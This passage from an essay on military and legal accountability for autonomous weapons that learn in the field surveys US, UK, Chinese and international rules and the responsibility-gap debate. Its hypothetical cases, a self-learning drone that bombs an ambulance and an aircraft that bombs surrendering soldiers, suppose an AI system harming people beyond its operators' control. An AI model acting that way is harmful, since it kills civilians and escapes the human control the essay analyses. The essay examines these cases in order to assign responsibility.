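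Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply these rules. CSIS wrote in 2022 that no part of the Defense Department had tried to get a weapon through the senior review. DefenseScoop reported in 2023 that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the updated process. Without a published decision, engineers and critics have to guess what "substantially differ" means.

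### The revision that was due in September

In June 2026, the White House gave the department 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. A federal law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Members of Congress could therefore learn of a revision before the public does.

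The presidential memorandum gives few clues about how a revision would treat learning. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system operates and correct it. That requirement would be hard to meet with a vehicle that learns under the ice without a radio link. The memorandum's ban on unapproved modifications applies to companies and adversaries, so it does not clearly cover changes that a system makes to itself.

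Observers disagree even about the direction of the change. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum as part of a turn toward caution. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he feared the department would move too fast to consider the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

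The department has moved faster on organisation. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the new command to be operating at an initial level. A single headquarters for unmanned systems could make it easier to identify who approved an update, but the memo's mission statement concerns building and sustaining large numbers of these systems.

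Congress could fill part of the gap. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and terminate an autonomous system's use of force. The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own version by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not finished work on them.

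### British, Chinese and international rules

The United Kingdom is bound by Article 36. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI that puts into practice ethical principles from 2022. Those principles require clear human responsibility for AI systems throughout their life. When the ministry explained them, it acknowledged that systems which learn and evolve after deployment may complicate control and accountability, but it insisted that people remain responsible. Under *JSP 936*, each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. An investigator can start with that officer, who may know no more than anyone else about what a vehicle has recently learned.

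China makes learning part of its definition of an unacceptable weapon. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

China's wording suggests that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, which makes the proposal much narrower than its criterion on learning alone. A quadcopter that taught itself to attack boats would seem to meet that last criterion, but it would fall outside the category if an operator could switch it off, however much it had learned. The criterion also depends on whose expectations count. If the designers record in advance what the weapon may learn, the criterion comes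 close to approving a range of changes.

The ICRC's 2021 position would prohibit more, as it recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This ban would not depend on whether a weapon learns. A quadcopter that adjusts one thrust value may remain predictable, while a network that no longer learns may be unpredictable in an unfamiliar city. The ICRC's test is better than asking whether a weapon learns because it concerns the harm that people on the ground face, but states would still have to agree on how predictable a weapon's effects must be.

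One international text, the State Department's political declaration on military AI, addresses learning systems directly. Issued in November 2023, it says that states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that self-learning or continuously updated systems keep their critical safety features. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, and an update can leave those features intact but make a network worse at recognising civilians.

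States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of experts since 2017. In 2019 the group adopted guiding principles, one of which is that people must retain responsibility because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. Its more recent work has centred on a "rolling text" of possible elements for an agreement, and the May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This raises the question of whether a commander can exercise judgement over a learning weapon whose software has changed since it was last tested.

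The group's mandate required it to report to the convention's Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. The UN had separately set 2026 as its target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reported that by July states had still not met the main goals, partly because they disagreed about definitions.

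### The argument for a responsibility gap

Suppose the armed quadcopter passes every review, learns something false during a patrol and bombs an ambulance. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be fairly to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
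2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on experience that it gathers after leaving its makers.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot, in principle, predict or fully control what it will do.
4. So they cannot fairly be held responsible for it.

Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer covered them.

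Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He considered blaming the programmers, but they may have warned the buyer that the machine could make such choices. He also considered blaming the commander, but the more the machine decides for itself, the less its actions follow from the commander's orders. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

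### Knowing the risk

Critics reply that a person can be blamed for taking a risk without foreseeing the exact accident. Suppose the quadcopter has an independent 1 in 200 chance of picking a wrong target in each attack. A commander who orders 100 attacks cannot predict which will go wrong, but the chance of at least one error is 39 per cent. If he thinks that risk is unacceptable, he should not send the aircraft, and if he sends it anyway, he can be blamed for that decision.

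On-board learning makes this reply harder to apply, because the commander no longer knows that the rate is one in 200. The false lesson might have raised it to one in ten. But he does know that the software may have changed since its last test, and he chooses whether to use an untested weapon near civilians. This is a good answer to the first premise, that responsibility depends on being able to predict what the machine will do, because knowing the danger can be enough to make him responsible.

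The reply works less well for a junior officer under orders to use a weapon that senior officials have certified as safe. She may have no say in what it learns and no way to inspect it. In that case, the officials who allowed it to keep learning had more control than she did and should carry more of the blame. The Department of Defense tells commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval, so a commander who sends the desert quadcopter into a city has broken a clear rule. When a commander stays within the rules, scrutiny should shift to the people who set them.

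A Pentagon official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The official also said that, under the department's directive, a human had always been "in the loop". But the 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a human in the loop, and that judgement can include deciding when and where to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

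An operator's responsibility depends on what she is able to do. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine from April 2026 envisages moving from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. If one operator monitors 20 quadcopters and each proposes an attack once a minute, she has three seconds per proposal, which is too little time to check whether a truck is an ambulance, let alone whether the network has learned to confuse the two. If an ambulance were hit, the fault would lie mostly with the people who gave her 20 aircraft to monitor.

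The argument about risk does not close a narrower gap in criminal law. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessly trusting a learning weapon might not be a war crime there. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but that rule applies only if the subordinate can commit a crime, which a machine cannot. National military law can still punish negligence or dereliction of duty. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the Pentagon's directive an inadequate response to the accountability problem.

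States remain liable even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare contains a similar rule. An army that releases a learning weapon therefore cannot blame the weapon. But a state may deny that an honest mistake was a violation, and victims usually have no court in which to challenge that denial. State liability would also not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for the deaths.

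Some accidents will happen even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. War already produces these, as when a shell with a hidden defect falls short. Supporters of learning can fairly say that a rare false lesson leads to the same kind of accident. The comparison fails if false lessons are common, because when an army expects them and keeps sending the aircraft, the resulting harm is no longer accidental in the ordinary sense.

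### Does the argument reach frozen models?

If the responsibility gap arises because nobody can predict each decision, it applies to frozen networks too. Fixed weights are no easier to interpret than changing ones, and Matthias included neural networks among the machines that cause the problem. The same unpredictability can arise without a neural network. CSIS describes the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that uses conventional software. It can circle for up to nine hours, then attack any radar whose signal matches its stored library. Whoever launches it knows what kind of target it will attack, but not which one.

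Just Security gives the case of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm hunts for them one by one and breaks the law in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Fixed software would not make this clearer, because the difficulty comes from the target's movement.

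If the gap arises because behaviour changes after testing, freezing the model removes most of it. A commander can know a frozen network's error rate in the conditions where testers measured it, and can refuse to use it elsewhere. If the system learns between missions, someone accepts the evidence for each new version and signs for it. If it learns during a mission, nobody signs for the changes. Someone has only approved the learning rule and its limits, before anyone knew what the vehicle would learn.

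Investigators also need to know what the drone had learned by the time it attacked. They can replay a frozen network from its version number and sensor record. For a network that retrains every five seconds, they would need 240 saved versions from a twenty-minute flight. Those versions would take up about 2 megabytes for a controller as small as RAPTOR's and 24 gigabytes for an image network with 25 million weights. A memory card can hold either, but it is lost if the drone destroys itself in the attack. The radio link is unlikely to have transmitted the image network's 24 gigabytes, so investigators may never establish which update led the drone to attack the ambulance.
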